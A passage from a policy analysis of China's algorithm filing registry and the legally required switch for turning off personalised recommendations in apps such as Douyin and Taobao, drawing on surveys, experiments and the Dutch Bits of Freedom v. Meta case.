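The CAC's records list only the filings it has granted, so they omit any algorithm whose provider should have filed and did not, though Trivium calls them a "definitive list" of public-facing generative algorithms.

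Estimating how many companies are missing requires knowing how many had a duty to file, and no one outside the government can calculate that number because the legal test has no official definition. Pi and colleagues report that in practice the duty reaches all public-facing AI services. If officials read the test as broadly for feeds and search engines, 740 entries looks low for a country where shopping, news, video, music and map apps all rank what they show, but 740 may be nearly complete if they read it narrowly.

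The generative entries pose the same problem, even though there are far more of them. A surge in filings could mean that more companies built generative tools, that more existing providers came forward, or that officials had begun to insist on filing. The CAC could separate these explanations by sampling apps from a store and checking how many had filed. Neither Pi and colleagues nor Trivium attempted this. Such a study would be useful, and it could start with a category such as video apps, where nearly every product has a feed.

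It is also hard to tell which entries are still current. Companies must report changes and, if they close a service, cancel its filing within twenty working days. But the CAC published its lists as separate files, and a file from 2022 still describes that year's companies and products. Trivium treated its 3,739 tools as operating in China, although a filing does not show that a tool is still available. AI start-ups fail often, so the number in operation could be well below the number filed. The CAC does publish some corrections, such as a change to one large-model filing in its notice for September and October 2026.

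Accuracy is the hardest of all to judge from a list, and having more entries doesn't make vague descriptions easier to check. A researcher could look for entries with near-identical wording, as in Alibaba's notices for Youku, Diantao and Amap, and ask whether the products work the same way. Copied wording would be a reason to inspect a company, but proving a description false still takes access to the system or a test of its behaviour.

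Pi and colleagues nonetheless argue that a register can be useful even when its individual records are poor, because the totals show patterns across companies and regions. The evidence from Trivium supports this. Knowing how many tools exist and who filed them helps a government decide where to look, but it does much less for a user who wants to know why an app showed a particular video.

### From Word files to a search page

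Until November 2026, the CAC released its lists from time to time as Word documents on its website. Pi and colleagues found no page where the public could search or filter them. Anyone who wanted to count the entries or find every algorithm from one company had to download the batches and combine them by hand.

An earlier account differs slightly. When the registry opened in March 2022, China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reported that companies could submit and track filings on the site and that ordinary users could get filing information there. Both accounts may be right, since a user could follow the compulsory link from an app to that company's entry and still be unable to browse the rest.

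On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced this system with a single site for filings on algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, and shut down the old algorithm and blockchain systems. In its notice that day, the regulator said one reason for the change was to make online filing and searching easier for companies and the public. The technology news site IT之家 (IT Home) looked at the new site and reported that visitors can search by company name, filing name or filing number.

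A user who sees a filing number in an app can now check that it exists and belongs to the company displaying it. A journalist can look up whether a company has filed at all, which makes it much easier to use the right to report violations under Article 30. Searching by company still requires the right name, because a brand often differs from the legal name of the company behind it, and a search for "Alibaba" might not bring up a filing by its logistics or office software business.

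The change does not appear to have given the public more information about each algorithm. Neither the CAC's notice nor IT之家's report mentions any new published field, and the self-assessments were never public. Neither mentions a way to download the whole database, which researchers would need to repeat the counts above. Eleven days after the new site opened, the CAC still published its September and October large-model totals as an announcement with an attachment.

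### Why companies file

Thousands of small firms have filed, most of them once, even though the Provisions' fines are too small to be much of a threat and the CAC would have to notice that a company had not filed before fining it. Two incentives outside the Provisions help explain this.

The first is access to app stores, and being denied it is far worse for a start-up than a fine. Pi and colleagues report that some stores, on regulators' instructions, have removed apps that broke the rules and now ask for an algorithm filing number before they accept a new one. The CAC used the same kind of pressure in 2018, when it ordered stores to block Toutiao.

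The evidence for these checks is thin given their importance. Pi and colleagues cite two press items, a *People's Daily* report from November 2025 on apps that broke the labelling rules for AI-generated content and a 2024 roundup of penalties against generative services. Both concern generative AI, so the checks may be stricter for a new image generator than for a new shopping app with a recommendation feed. A check on new listings would also miss websites and existing apps that add a feed in an update.

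The Provisions let a company launch first and file within ten working days. If an app store asks for the filing number up front, the company has to file first and may wait up to six weeks to reach that store's customers, because the CAC may take 30 working days to process the filing. The form fits the written rule better than this practice, since it has a field for monthly active users, which an unreleased app does not have.

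Pi and colleagues go further, describing filing as a condition of market access and deployment without a number as illegal. For recommendation algorithms, this overstates the Provisions, which allow a service to run before it has filed. The description fits large models much better. A 19 November notice from Beijing's internet regulator, 网信北京's *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026), describes registration as the procedure that allows apps built on filed models to go online, and announces 106 newly registered apps. The difference is easy to miss because officials call both the ten-day duty and the large-model procedure "filing" (备案).

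Display rules add commercial pressure on model suppliers to file. The CAC tells generative apps to show the name and the filing or registration number of the model they use. An app that relies on a filed model also qualifies for the lighter registration procedure. A supplier that has not filed is therefore less attractive to business customers, who would face more paperwork.

The second incentive is money. Pi and colleagues write that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about US$140,000) per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine under the Provisions. Their source is a 2024 notice from the industry bureau of Nanshan, a district of the city, so the figure is probably the maximum under a district scheme and not a payment available across Shenzhen. A typical applicant may receive much less. Even a fraction would matter to a small firm, and could encourage companies to file several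 algorithms where one would do. Comparisons between regions should allow for this, because a city that pays for filings will tend to have more of them.

According to Pi and colleagues, both the stores and the subsidy scheme require a registered algorithm. For an ordinary algorithm filing, the CAC issues the number once the paperwork is complete. Companies therefore have a strong reason to file, but no extra reason to describe their algorithms precisely.

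## The off switch in Douyin, Taobao and other apps

Most app users will never look up a registry entry, but they can use the off switch that the Provisions require, and outsiders can test it without access to the company. A switch may be hard to find, or easy to find but have little effect. The evidence is good on whether the big apps have a switch, patchy on whether users can find it, and thin on whether it works.

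### The switches of March 2022

On 16 March 2022, two weeks after the Provisions took effect, the state-run *Economic Daily* reported that, as of 15 March, users of several big apps could turn off personalised recommendations with one click. Pandaily's English summary, *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close "Personalize Recommendations"*, lists eight: Douyin, Toutiao, Taobao, Weibo, Tencent's WeChat, the search engine Baidu, the restaurant-review app Dianping and the lifestyle-sharing app Xiaohongshu.

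"One click" described only the last step, because most apps buried the setting deep in their menus, as Pandaily noted in the same article. Five days later, Li (2022) complained in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, an opinion piece in the state-run *China Daily*, that companies had hidden the button among their privacy and advertising settings because they did not want users to have it. Xiong Jie, who works in IT and wrote the commentary of 2 March 2022 that CSIS translated, was looking for the switches and still took some time to find them in several major apps, including Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu.

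### Counting the taps

These complaints contain no measurements, but some companies explain how to reach the switch. Alibaba does so in notices about the algorithms of three of its apps: 1688 (a wholesale marketplace), Diantao and Amap. The instructions for Douyin come from a weaker source, the tutorial *How to set up and cancel Douyin personalized recommendations* (DDD, 2024).

| App | Date | Route | Taps |
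|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | November 2022 | My, Settings, Privacy, Recommendation Management, Settings of Personalised Recommendations | At least 5 |
| Diantao | March 2023 | Settings, Privacy Settings, Personalised Recommendation | At least 3 |
| Douyin | May 2024 | Me, three-line menu, Settings, Privacy Settings, Personalised Recommendation | 5 |
| Amap | March 2025 | My, Settings, About Amap, Privacy Settings, personalised recommendation | 5 |

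The table can't be used to rank the apps, because its dates are years apart and companies redesign their menus. But it shows that all four put the switch in a settings menu, away from the feed it controls. Amap's is under "About Amap", where users might not think to look for a choice about restaurant recommendations. The company seems aware of this, since it tells users who can't find the button to contact customer service.

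Alibaba puts other controls in the feed, while the switch that ends personalisation is several screens away. On 1688, a user can press and hold the picture of a recommended product and block similar products or the whole category. Diantao users can do the same with a live-stream host or a type of stream. These controls improve the personalisation because they give the algorithm more information about the user's tastes.

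### What the feed becomes

Xiong's test of Zhihu is the most specific account of what happens after a user turns off personalised recommendations. The recommendations stopped, but by his rough count the app's "Select" page then showed no more than three new items a day, while answers from many days earlier kept reappearing. Several times he saw the same item twice on the first page. Zhihu could have filled the page from its list of most popular questions without knowing anything about him, but nothing from that list ever appeared there. Xiong suspected that the company was cutting the supply of content to push users into turning personalisation back on.

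This was one person using one app in the first days of the rule, and Zhihu may simply have built the unpersonalised page in a hurry. His account doesn't show whether the company later improved it. Still, the problem he found matters, because a company can comply with the wording of Article 17 while making the alternative so dull that nobody keeps using it.

Descriptions of Douyin's feed after personalisation is turned off are vaguer. DDD warns that content becomes "random and irrelevant", which is probably loose wording for a feed ranked on popularity or similar features. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues, economists at Peking University, describe the feature to their survey participants as ending recommendations based on "personal preferences and usage habits". But for a December 2024 experiment that needed a group without personalisation, they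 asked participants to log out and use Douyin as guests rather than use the switch, and could check this from each account's online status. Logging out is easier to monitor, so their choice is not evidence that the switch fails, but studies of Douyin without personalisation do not necessarily test the switch.

Part of the difficulty is that "off" has no settled meaning. Article 17 refers to a user's "individual characteristics" without listing them. Xiong explains that a company may hold thousands of pieces of information about an ordinary user, including age, region, occupation, phone model and past purchases as well as clicks. Suppose an app stops using a woman's viewing history but still shows her what is popular among owners of expensive phones in Chengdu. The app would still be choosing content by two facts about her, but the company might argue that her more generic feed was unpersonalised.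 Alibaba could make this argument more easily because its notices refer to group preferences.

An outsider could test an off switch without seeing any code. They would create two accounts, watch only football on one and only cooking on the other for a week, then turn off personalized recommendations on both and record the next few hundred videos on each. If football still made up 30 percent of the first feed and 5 percent of the second, the app would still be using the viewing history. Repeating the check after restarting the app and again after an update would show whether the setting had stayed off. Using accounts with different phones and locations would show whether those differences still affected the feed. A newspaper could afford this test, and a regulator could run it on every large app in the country.

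In a later trial registered in May 2025, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) planned to collect screenshots of the setting from 1,200 Douyin users over several weeks. The design allows for people who switch recommendations off and later switch them back on, and includes survey questions about why. A screenshot alone could not show whether a user had changed their mind or the app had reset the choice.

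### The other laws that require a choice

Article 17 was neither the first Chinese rule of this kind nor the strictest. Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, requires sellers and platforms that tailor search results to a consumer's interests and habits to also offer results that are not based on personal characteristics. The wording covers Taobao's search results but not the recommendations on its home page.

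The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, filled that gap. Article 24 requires anyone who uses automated decision-making to push information or marketing to individuals to offer either an option that does not target personal characteristics or a convenient way to refuse. The Provisions used nearly the same pair of alternatives four months later. As Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Understanding Chinese Internet Users' Perceptions*, Article 24 also gives people a separate right to demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect their interests, or to reject them.

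The newest rule is the State Council's *Regulations for the Administration of Network Data Security*, issued on 24 September 2024 and in force since 1 January 2025. In AppInChina's translation, *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, Article 42 requires platforms that use automated decision-making to push information to provide an off option that is "easy to understand, access and operate". Platforms must also let users refuse pushed information and delete the tags attached to those users. According to China Justice Observer, the clause responds to the difficulty of opting out.

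| Rule | In force since | What the user must be offered | Highest fine on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Law, Art. 18 | January 2019 | Search results not based on personal characteristics | 500,000 yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Art. 24 | November 2021 | An untargeted option, or a convenient way to refuse | 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover |
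| The Provisions, Art. 17 | March 2022 | An untargeted option, or a convenient way to switch the service off | 100,000 yuan |
| Network data regulations, Art. 42 | January 2025 | An off option that is easy to understand, access and operate | 1 million yuan |

Article 42 closes a gap in Article 17, so a company can no longer argue that it may put the untargeted option anywhere in its menus. But the State Council did not define "easy", so how many taps are acceptable is still open to argument. The article also does not require a user's choice to stay in effect.

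Given the table, the Provisions' small fine also matters less. A feed that ignores a user's choice is using personal information, so under the order of precedence in Article 31, the heavier penalties of the Personal Information Protection Law would normally come first. For ordinary breaches, though, the privacy law also starts with an order to correct the problem, and its 50 million yuan maximum is for grave cases. Under AppInChina's text of Article 55, the 2025 regulations follow the same sequence. A regulator can confiscate illegal income at the first step, but can impose fines or close a business only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the circumstances are serious. Executives can then be fined up to 100,000 yuan personally, as much as the Provisions allow for the whole company.

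### The opt-in that did not survive

Xiong suggested a simpler answer to hidden switches, which was to follow European privacy law and require users' express permission before personalising anything. Chinese officials had already drafted a similar rule. Article 49 of the November 2021 draft of the network data regulations, translated in DigiChina's *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021), would have required platforms to get separate consent to collect personal information for recommendations. Separate consent means asking about that one use outside the general privacy policy. The article would also have given users a one-click off option, the ability to reset or adjust the characteristics used to target them, and a right to delete the personal information behind the recommendations.

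Comments on the draft closed on 13 December 2021. The State Council approved the final version on 30 August 2024, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Draft Regulations on the Administration of Network Data Security*. Article 42 of the final version omits the draft's requirements for separate consent, a one-click option and resettable parameters. It also limits the right to delete to user tags, which Article 17 already covered. The drafters may have yielded to platforms, whose advertising depends on targeting, but that is a guess.

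The opt-in would probably have changed more than any improvement to the menus, because people who never open the settings would have had to make a choice. But companies could have asked for consent on the first screen with a large "agree" button, and most people in a hurry would have pressed it. The 30 Chinese internet users whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed in 2022 could recognise excessive data collection but struggled to notice when a platform had failed to ask for separate consent. An opt-in also needs a rule against shutting out people who refuse.

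In January 2026 the CAC published a draft on how apps collect and use personal information. Apps would generally have to keep serving users who refuse or withdraw consent, according to Jiang's *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage* (2026). Mondaq's *New Regulations on Personal Information Collection and Use by Internet Applications* reports that the draft also repeats the duty to let users turn off personalised recommendations. The consultation closed on 9 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

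### How well companies complied

The most systematic study of the privacy law's effect on big platforms is by Zhou and colleagues, most of them at City University of Hong Kong. They compared the privacy policies of 13 popular platforms, including WeChat, Weibo, Xiaohongshu, Douyin, Taobao and Toutiao, before and after the law took effect. Legal researchers on the team rated the later policies as compliant, partly compliant or silent on each of the law's main requirements.

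Twelve of the 13 policies were only partly compliant on automated decision-making, which covers personalised feeds, and Alipay's did not mention the subject. Four companies (WeChat, Douyin, Kuaishou and Taobao) had changed what they wrote about it. Three platforms, including Xiaohongshu, offered no way to withdraw consent, and four required more than five steps, including Alipay, which required eight.

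These figures describe written policies, and withdrawing consent is a broader act than turning off a feed. Each policy was also the company's first after November 2021, so most of them probably predate the switches of March 2022. The study therefore gives a good picture of where the companies started, but it can't show whether the Provisions improved matters. In judging how easily users could copy their data, the team treated five steps as the limit of convenience. By that standard, the switches in Douyin and Amap would just pass, while the one in 1688 would fail if the last tap on the switch counted as a sixth step.

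The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) checks apps more regularly than any other body. MIIT (2019) ordered a special campaign against apps that infringe users' rights. One of the faults it covered was "forcing users to use targeted push", which meant using people's searches and browsing for targeting without offering a way to turn this off. The ministry was therefore looking for missing off switches more than two years before the Provisions took effect. It extended the campaign in July 2020 with *工业和信息化部纵深推进APP侵犯用户权益专项整治行动* (MIIT, 2020).

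The ministry publicly names apps that break the rules and gives them a deadline to comply. Deng's *Beijing orders fresh batch of apps* reports that in November 2021 it listed 38 apps, including some run by Tencent and Alibaba, and gave them until 9 November to fix the problems. It criticized Xiaohongshu for collecting too much data. Global Times' *38 problematic mobile apps revealed for infringing upon users' rights* (2022) describes another list of 38, drawn up after outside testing firms sampled apps. Apps that don't comply face removal from app stores. In *Communication Message*, a notice on Apple's developer forum, Apple warned a developer that the ministry would demand its app's removal from the China App Store unless the developer complied by 20 April 2026.

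Over time, however, the main faults listed have shifted away from personalisation. The 2022 list focused on pop-ups and repeated permission requests. Digital Policy Alert's *MIIT notice for apps infringing user rights and interests in March 2024* (2024) describes windows that users cannot close, illegal data collection, and "shake" advertisements, which open another app when the phone moves. Deep News' *Regulatory Crackdown on Misleading App Redirects and Pop-ups* reports much the same faults in the list of 21 May 2026, which named 31 apps and software kits, including Himalaya and Baidu Netdisk.

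Testers may rarely find an off switch missing because almost every app now has one, or because they concentrate on what they can see on the screen in a few minutes. The lists show which apps failed but not how many passed, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The 2019 description of forced push would not cover an app with a working switch five taps down, or one whose unpersonalised feed is nearly empty. The ministry has since made its testing more formal. In MIIT's *关于2023年第三季度电信服务质量的通告* (2023), it announced an industry standard for evaluating how apps protect users' rights, and pressed app stores to check apps before and after listing them. Comparing feeds before and after the switch is turned off would be a useful addition to such tests.

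### Europe and the choice that kept resetting

The European Union has a similar rule but enforces it differently. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms* explains that these are services used by more than 10 percent of Europeans. The Chinese duty has no size threshold, but European law is more exact about where the control belongs. Under Article 27(3), a platform that offers several ways of ranking must let users choose between them directly and easily, in the part of the service where the ranking happens, and Article 25 bans manipulative design.

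Meta could say it had an off switch because it offered Facebook and Instagram users a feed without profiling. According to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, however, the company hid that feed behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as their messages. The profiled feed also came back whenever a user reopened the app or moved to another section.

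In September 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta for an urgent order before the parliamentary elections of 29 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) follows the case from start to appeal. Meta argued that any order should lapse after the elections, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. The court reasoned that users who have actively chosen the unprofiled feed do not give up that choice by moving around the app, and that asking them again at every visit leads to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice, and to make the option directly accessible on the Facebook home page, in Reels (the short-video section of both apps) and on Instagram's Android home page. The court's model was Meta's own comments section, where users can press "For you"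 or "Latest" on the spot. Douyin's switch, as DDD described it, would very probably fail that standard.

The penalties were also much larger. Meta faced €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. One day's penalty was about 800,000 yuan, eight times the highest fine in the Provisions and not far below the 1 million yuan maximum in the 2025 regulations. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment* (2026), delivered on 10 March, doubled the cap to €10 million because Meta could have reached the old one in 50 days, which the judges considered too little pressure for such a wealthy company. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

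Enforcement was still slow for such an urgent case. On 28 October, the day before the elections, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4 percent of users were not due to see them until mid-March. By then the company had withdrawn half of its grounds of appeal, including its challenge to the finding that it had broken the Act, though it said it would contest that finding in separate proceedings.

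The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small "v" beside "For you" on Instagram was too obscure, finding that people know it as the sign for a drop-down menu. It did not rule on the features users lose by choosing the unprofiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had attached no claim to that point. Xiong saw a similar problem on Zhihu, and neither Europe nor China clearly limits how much worse a company may make the unprofiled feed.

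Who can bring a case may matter as much as how the rule is worded. Bits of Freedom did not need a regulator to bring its case, and Fabbri notes that the European Commission, the Act's main enforcer for the largest platforms, had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3). In China, an individual can sue over a refused request under the Personal Information Protection Law, but only prosecutors, consumer organisations specified by law and bodies chosen by the CAC can bring collective cases. A group like Bits of Freedom would need the CAC's approval to bring a case like the one in Amsterdam.

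The Dutch result is not final. Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May 2026 that Meta had taken the procedural questions to the Dutch Supreme Court. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version of Facebook and Instagram that the rest of the EU still has.

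## How many users switch personalisation off

No Chinese platform appears to have published the share of its users who have personalisation switched off, and no regulator or research team appears to have measured it. The companies could easily produce the figure. Douyin or Taobao has to check whether an account has opted out before picking the next item to show it, so each company must hold a record of every user's setting.

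The Provisions do not oblige companies to share that record. Article 17, as quoted in the commentary that CSIS translated, does not mention counting or reporting, and published accounts of the filing form mention no field for how many people use an app's personalisation controls. A switch therefore satisfies the rule equally well whether half of all users have set it or nobody has. The 2025 network data regulations require the option to be easy to use, but a regulator checking this would also lack usage figures, the most obvious evidence.

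### The survey of December 2021

The most detailed survey on the subject predates the Provisions by three months. Xu and Cheng (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, sent out 15 million questionnaires through the payment app Alipay and the survey site Wenjuanxing, and received 6,941 valid replies. That is about 0.05 percent, or one reply for every 2,160 questionnaires. Three of the answers bear on the off switch, and they seem to contradict one another:

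| What the question was about | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What respondents usually do to avoid harm from algorithms | Turn off personalised recommendations | Over 45% |
| Companies recommending goods on the basis of gender, tastes, location, purchases and browsing | Want the function off | 28.99% |
| Advertising chosen by algorithm | Prefer the same adverts for everyone | 7.17% |

More people said they turn personalisation off than said they want it off, which makes sense only if the two questions measured different things. The question behind the 45 percent figure presupposed that algorithms can do harm and listed precautions to choose from. Slightly more people (47.27 percent) chose refusing unreasonable requests for data. The question didn't specify an app or a period, so someone who had turned off targeted adverts once in a single app, or who only intended to, could honestly tick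 the box.

The 28.99 percent figure reflects what respondents said they wanted for shopping recommendations, just after the question had listed the personal data involved. The 7.17 percent figure concerns adverts, which keep coming whether or not an algorithm chooses them, so respondents were choosing between relevant and irrelevant adverts. About a quarter favoured fully individual advertising, and most of the rest accepted some targeting. A person could want an unpersonalised news feed and still prefer adverts for things they might buy.

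None of the three is a measure of uptake, which has to be counted from the settings in each app. The sample is also a problem, since two-thirds of respondents were men. Xu and Cheng answer that a low response rate does not by itself bias a survey and that their respondents varied widely in age, region and income. They are right about the first point, but people who fill in an unsolicited questionnaire about algorithms probably care more about algorithms than those who ignore it. The 45 percent is roughly 3,100 people, and their answers are very weak evidence about the other 14.99 million who received the questionnaire.

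The answers on awareness are more useful, because respondents were unusually interested in the subject and the survey therefore probably understates how little the public knows. Of those surveyed, 56 percent were unclear whether companies used algorithms, and 65 percent did not understand what companies used them for. Only 8 percent had read any of the rules on algorithm safety, and 31 percent knew nothing about them. Better-educated respondents were more likely to say they switched recommendations off. Among those with a high-school education or less, 16 percent had taken none of the listed precautions.

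### Later surveys

Xu and Cheng planned to repeat their survey once the rules were in force, which would have allowed a comparison over time. Later surveys are less informative about the switch. *The Impact of Personalized Content Recommendation Close on Continuous Use Intention* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) cites a press article whose headline reports that half of respondents would choose to turn algorithmic recommendation off. The headline is weak evidence of what people intend to do, and it does not show how many have turned recommendation off.

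In July 2026 the *China Youth Daily* published a survey of 1,343 people born in 1990 or later. *当算法“秒懂”，92.8%受访青年有被“支配”的烦恼* (杜, 2026) reports that 92.8 percent were troubled by being "dominated" by algorithms, a loaded word that makes agreement easy. Asked what annoyed them most, 62.1 percent chose repeated recommendations of similar content. The published results don't include the share who had switched personalisation off. One student interviewed for the article, Lu Qi, had done so because she wanted to see good material outside what she already knew.

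The gap between the 92.8 percent and the 7 percent who wanted uniform adverts mainly shows how much the answer depends on the question. People can complain without giving anything up, but switching personalisation off changes what they see that evening.

### The arithmetic of uptake

To count towards uptake, a user must know that the switch exists, be able to find it, want personalisation off, and then keep it off. If each share counts only the people who got through the step before, then:

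uptake = know × find × want × keep

The shares in this example and the next are invented. Suppose half of an app's users know about the switch, 60 percent of those can find it, 30 percent of those want personalisation off, and half of the people who switch it off leave it off. Then only 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5 percent of all users end up with personalisation off, although 30 percent of those who can find the switch want it off.

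The same total can also come from very different apps:

| Step (invented figures) | App A: users like the feed | App B: users cannot get out |
|---|---|---|
| Know about the switch | 90% | 40% |
| Can find it | 90% | 45% |
| Want personalisation off | 6% | 50% |
| Keep it off | 93% | 50% |
| Uptake | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A regulator with only the bottom row could not tell whether there were grounds to accuse either company of breaking the rules. The figure would still be useful, because a change after a menu redesign, or a large gap between two similar video apps, would be a reason to ask for the other rows.

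The table should not be filled in from surveys. The formula needs the share who want personalisation off among people who know about the switch and can find it, and that share may differ from the share in the general population. Xu and Cheng found that among respondents who understood what companies use algorithms for, 56 percent thought recommendation algorithms invaded their privacy, compared with 62 percent of respondents who did not understand this. If that pattern holds for the switch, the people who could use it are a little less worried than the people who have never heard of it.

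### A buried setting and a direct question

Shortly before the Provisions took effect, Angela Huyue Zhang, then director of the Centre for Chinese Law at the University of Hong Kong, predicted that the off switch would have little effect on Chinese technology companies. In Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, she guessed that most consumers would not opt out, because they would not bother with the extra step or would not realise they could. Not realising is a failure at the "know" step. Not bothering reflects both effort and indifference, since someone who cared more would put up with a few more taps.

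After more than four years, nobody outside the companies can say whether her prediction was right. Xu and Cheng's findings on awareness are at least consistent with it, and so is the fact that the switches are several menus deep.

Zhang contrasted this with a rule that makes companies ask first, such as the opt-in in the November 2021 draft of the network data regulations, which she expected to be far more disruptive. As evidence, she cited Apple, where 84 percent of iPhone users refused when the company began asking them whether apps could track them. A prompt raises the refusal rate because it brings the first two steps to almost 100 percent, takes away the default, and makes "no" as easy to press as "yes".

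If App A in the invented example put a neutral question on everyone's first screen, uptake would rise from 4.5 percent to 0.06 × 0.93 = 5.6 percent. In App B, which also started at 4.5 percent, it would rise to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The question would therefore reveal a difference between the apps that their original uptake did not show.

Apple's 84 percent probably overstates how many people would refuse a similar prompt on Douyin. Apple asked about tracking people's activity across other companies' apps and websites, and refusing makes almost no visible difference to the user. People who refuse a personalised video feed notice the difference within minutes, and some would change their minds. Wording also matters, because people are more likely to refuse when asked "Allow this app to track you?" than "Keep seeing videos you like?"

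Zhang doubted that an opt-in would ultimately benefit consumers. If users refused personalisation at a rate like Apple's, she argued, data would become much more expensive to collect and use, free apps would start to charge, and merchants would pass on their higher costs. How serious these effects would be depends on how many people would refuse and how much platforms would lose from each refusal. An unpersonalised feed can still carry adverts, so the loss is smaller than it might seem. Platforms are best placed to estimate it but have not published an estimate.

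### Experiments on going without personalisation

The last two steps, wanting personalisation off and keeping it off, are easier to study by experiment. The best-known attempts come from economists at Peking University and their co-authors, who have registered several Douyin trials with similar titles. Registration records a study's design, but it does not show whether the study took place as planned or what it found.

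*A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, a study registration by Gao and colleagues (2022), describes three groups of about 75 people, drawn from university students and the general population. For four weeks from 31 May 2022, one group was to log out of Douyin so that the algorithm stopped working for them, another was to stop using the app, and a control group was to do neither.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, a short summary of results, almost certainly describes the same experiment, since the groups and length match. The researchers gave participants incentives to take part in the treatments. Compared with the control group, those who went without personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks ended, felt that they worked or studied more efficiently, and thought worse of the app. Those who gave up Douyin showed no significant change in usage afterwards and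 had worse mental health. Neither treatment changed cognitive ability or political polarisation.

Logging out, the milder treatment, had the more lasting effect on use. Perhaps people who kept watching a duller Douyin lost some of the habit, while people who stayed away for a month simply came back. But the summary gives no effect sizes, and with 75 people in a group, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Logging out also removes more than personalisation, because guests lose their messages and the accounts they follow. The researchers chose who would go without, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many users would make that choice themselves.

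Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, planned a larger version of the experiment with 250 people in each group, running from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. Participants who stayed logged out would earn an extra 10 yuan a week (about US$1.40), and a program would check their accounts eight times a day. A survey would also ask whether participants were willing to use the actual off switch for personalisation, unwilling, or uncertain. Comparing the groups' answers would show whether a month without personalisation makes people more willing to give it up. No results appear to be available.

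**Information, 2025.** Only the third trial was designed to test whether people would use the switch of their own accord. Gao and colleagues planned to check the settings of 1,200 Douyin users by screenshot and divide those users into three groups of 400. One group would read that switching personalisation off helps prevent overuse, then a week later that it broadens the range of information people see. A second group would read the same messages in reverse order, and a control group would read unrelated text of similar length. A final survey would follow four weeks after the main study ended.

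Comparing the groups after the first week would show which message works better. After the second week, both treatment groups would have read both messages, so any remaining difference would be due to the order in which they read them.

The plan gives the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect as 9.9 percentage points. That figure is based on the most cautious assumption, that about half of users have personalisation switched off, which is surely far from the truth. If 5 percent of the control group had it off, a trial of this size could detect a rise to about 10 percent. It would probably miss a rise to 8 percent, which in an app with 500 million users would be another 15 million people.

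Two features of the design limit what the trial could show about ordinary users. First, everyone, including the control group, must open the page with the switch to take the screenshot, so the trial skips the "know" and "find" steps and mainly tests whether a message makes people want to switch personalisation off. Second, the message's claim about overuse rests on earlier work by the same team, whose Douyin experiment had people log out rather than use the switch. Readers of the message may therefore expect more from the switch than anyone has shown it to deliver.

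If the researchers collect the first set of screenshots before participants read any message, the share with personalisation already off would measure uptake of the opt-out among paid survey-takers, though not among Douyin's users in general.

The same trial appears to be listed twice on the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's register of trials. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025) call their entry, *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function*, a pilot, but its size, dates and messages match those of the main entry. The pilot grew from 600 to 1,200 users and its start moved from February to May 2025, according to the change log (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). The main entry was still marked "In development" in April 2026, nine months after the planned end date, and no results seem to have appeared.

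### What happened when people used the switch

Two other teams studied people who had turned off recommendations in their apps. For *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) asked students at Chinese universities to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps, some for a single laboratory session and others for four weeks. They report that this made the students more willing to wait for a reward. The effect came entirely from men, which they attribute to men's taste for more stimulating videos.

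The team registered the study in May 2025, two years after finishing it, so the registration cannot show whether they had planned to compare men and women. Researchers who compare enough subgroups can easily find differences by chance. The experiments began in April 2021, so some participants may have used switches that predated the Provisions.

Wang and colleagues followed 53 experienced social media users for three days after personalised recommendations were turned off, interviewing them and sending them short questionnaires as they used their phones. The users found the content worse and more repetitive. They felt anxious and worn out, and became less absorbed and less inclined to keep using the app. The researchers concluded that apps should offer several levels of personalisation to spare people something like withdrawal.

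Three days covers only the period when the change is most noticeable. After a month, people might get used to a plainer feed, as the Peking University participants perhaps did, or they might give up on it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 34 users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, describes one user who turned Xiaohongshu's personalisation off, used the app less, and then turned it back on.

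| Study | How people lost personalisation | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Logged out for four weeks | About 75 per group planned | Summary only |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Logged out for four weeks, for pay | 250 per group planned | None found |
| Gao and colleagues, information trial | Their own choice, after reading a message | 400 per group planned | None found |
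| Gong and colleagues | Turned recommendations off when asked | About 300 in the laboratory and 200 in the field planned | Summary only |
| Wang and colleagues | Recommendations off for three days | 53 | More anxiety, less wish to continue |

### Satisfied users or obstructed ones

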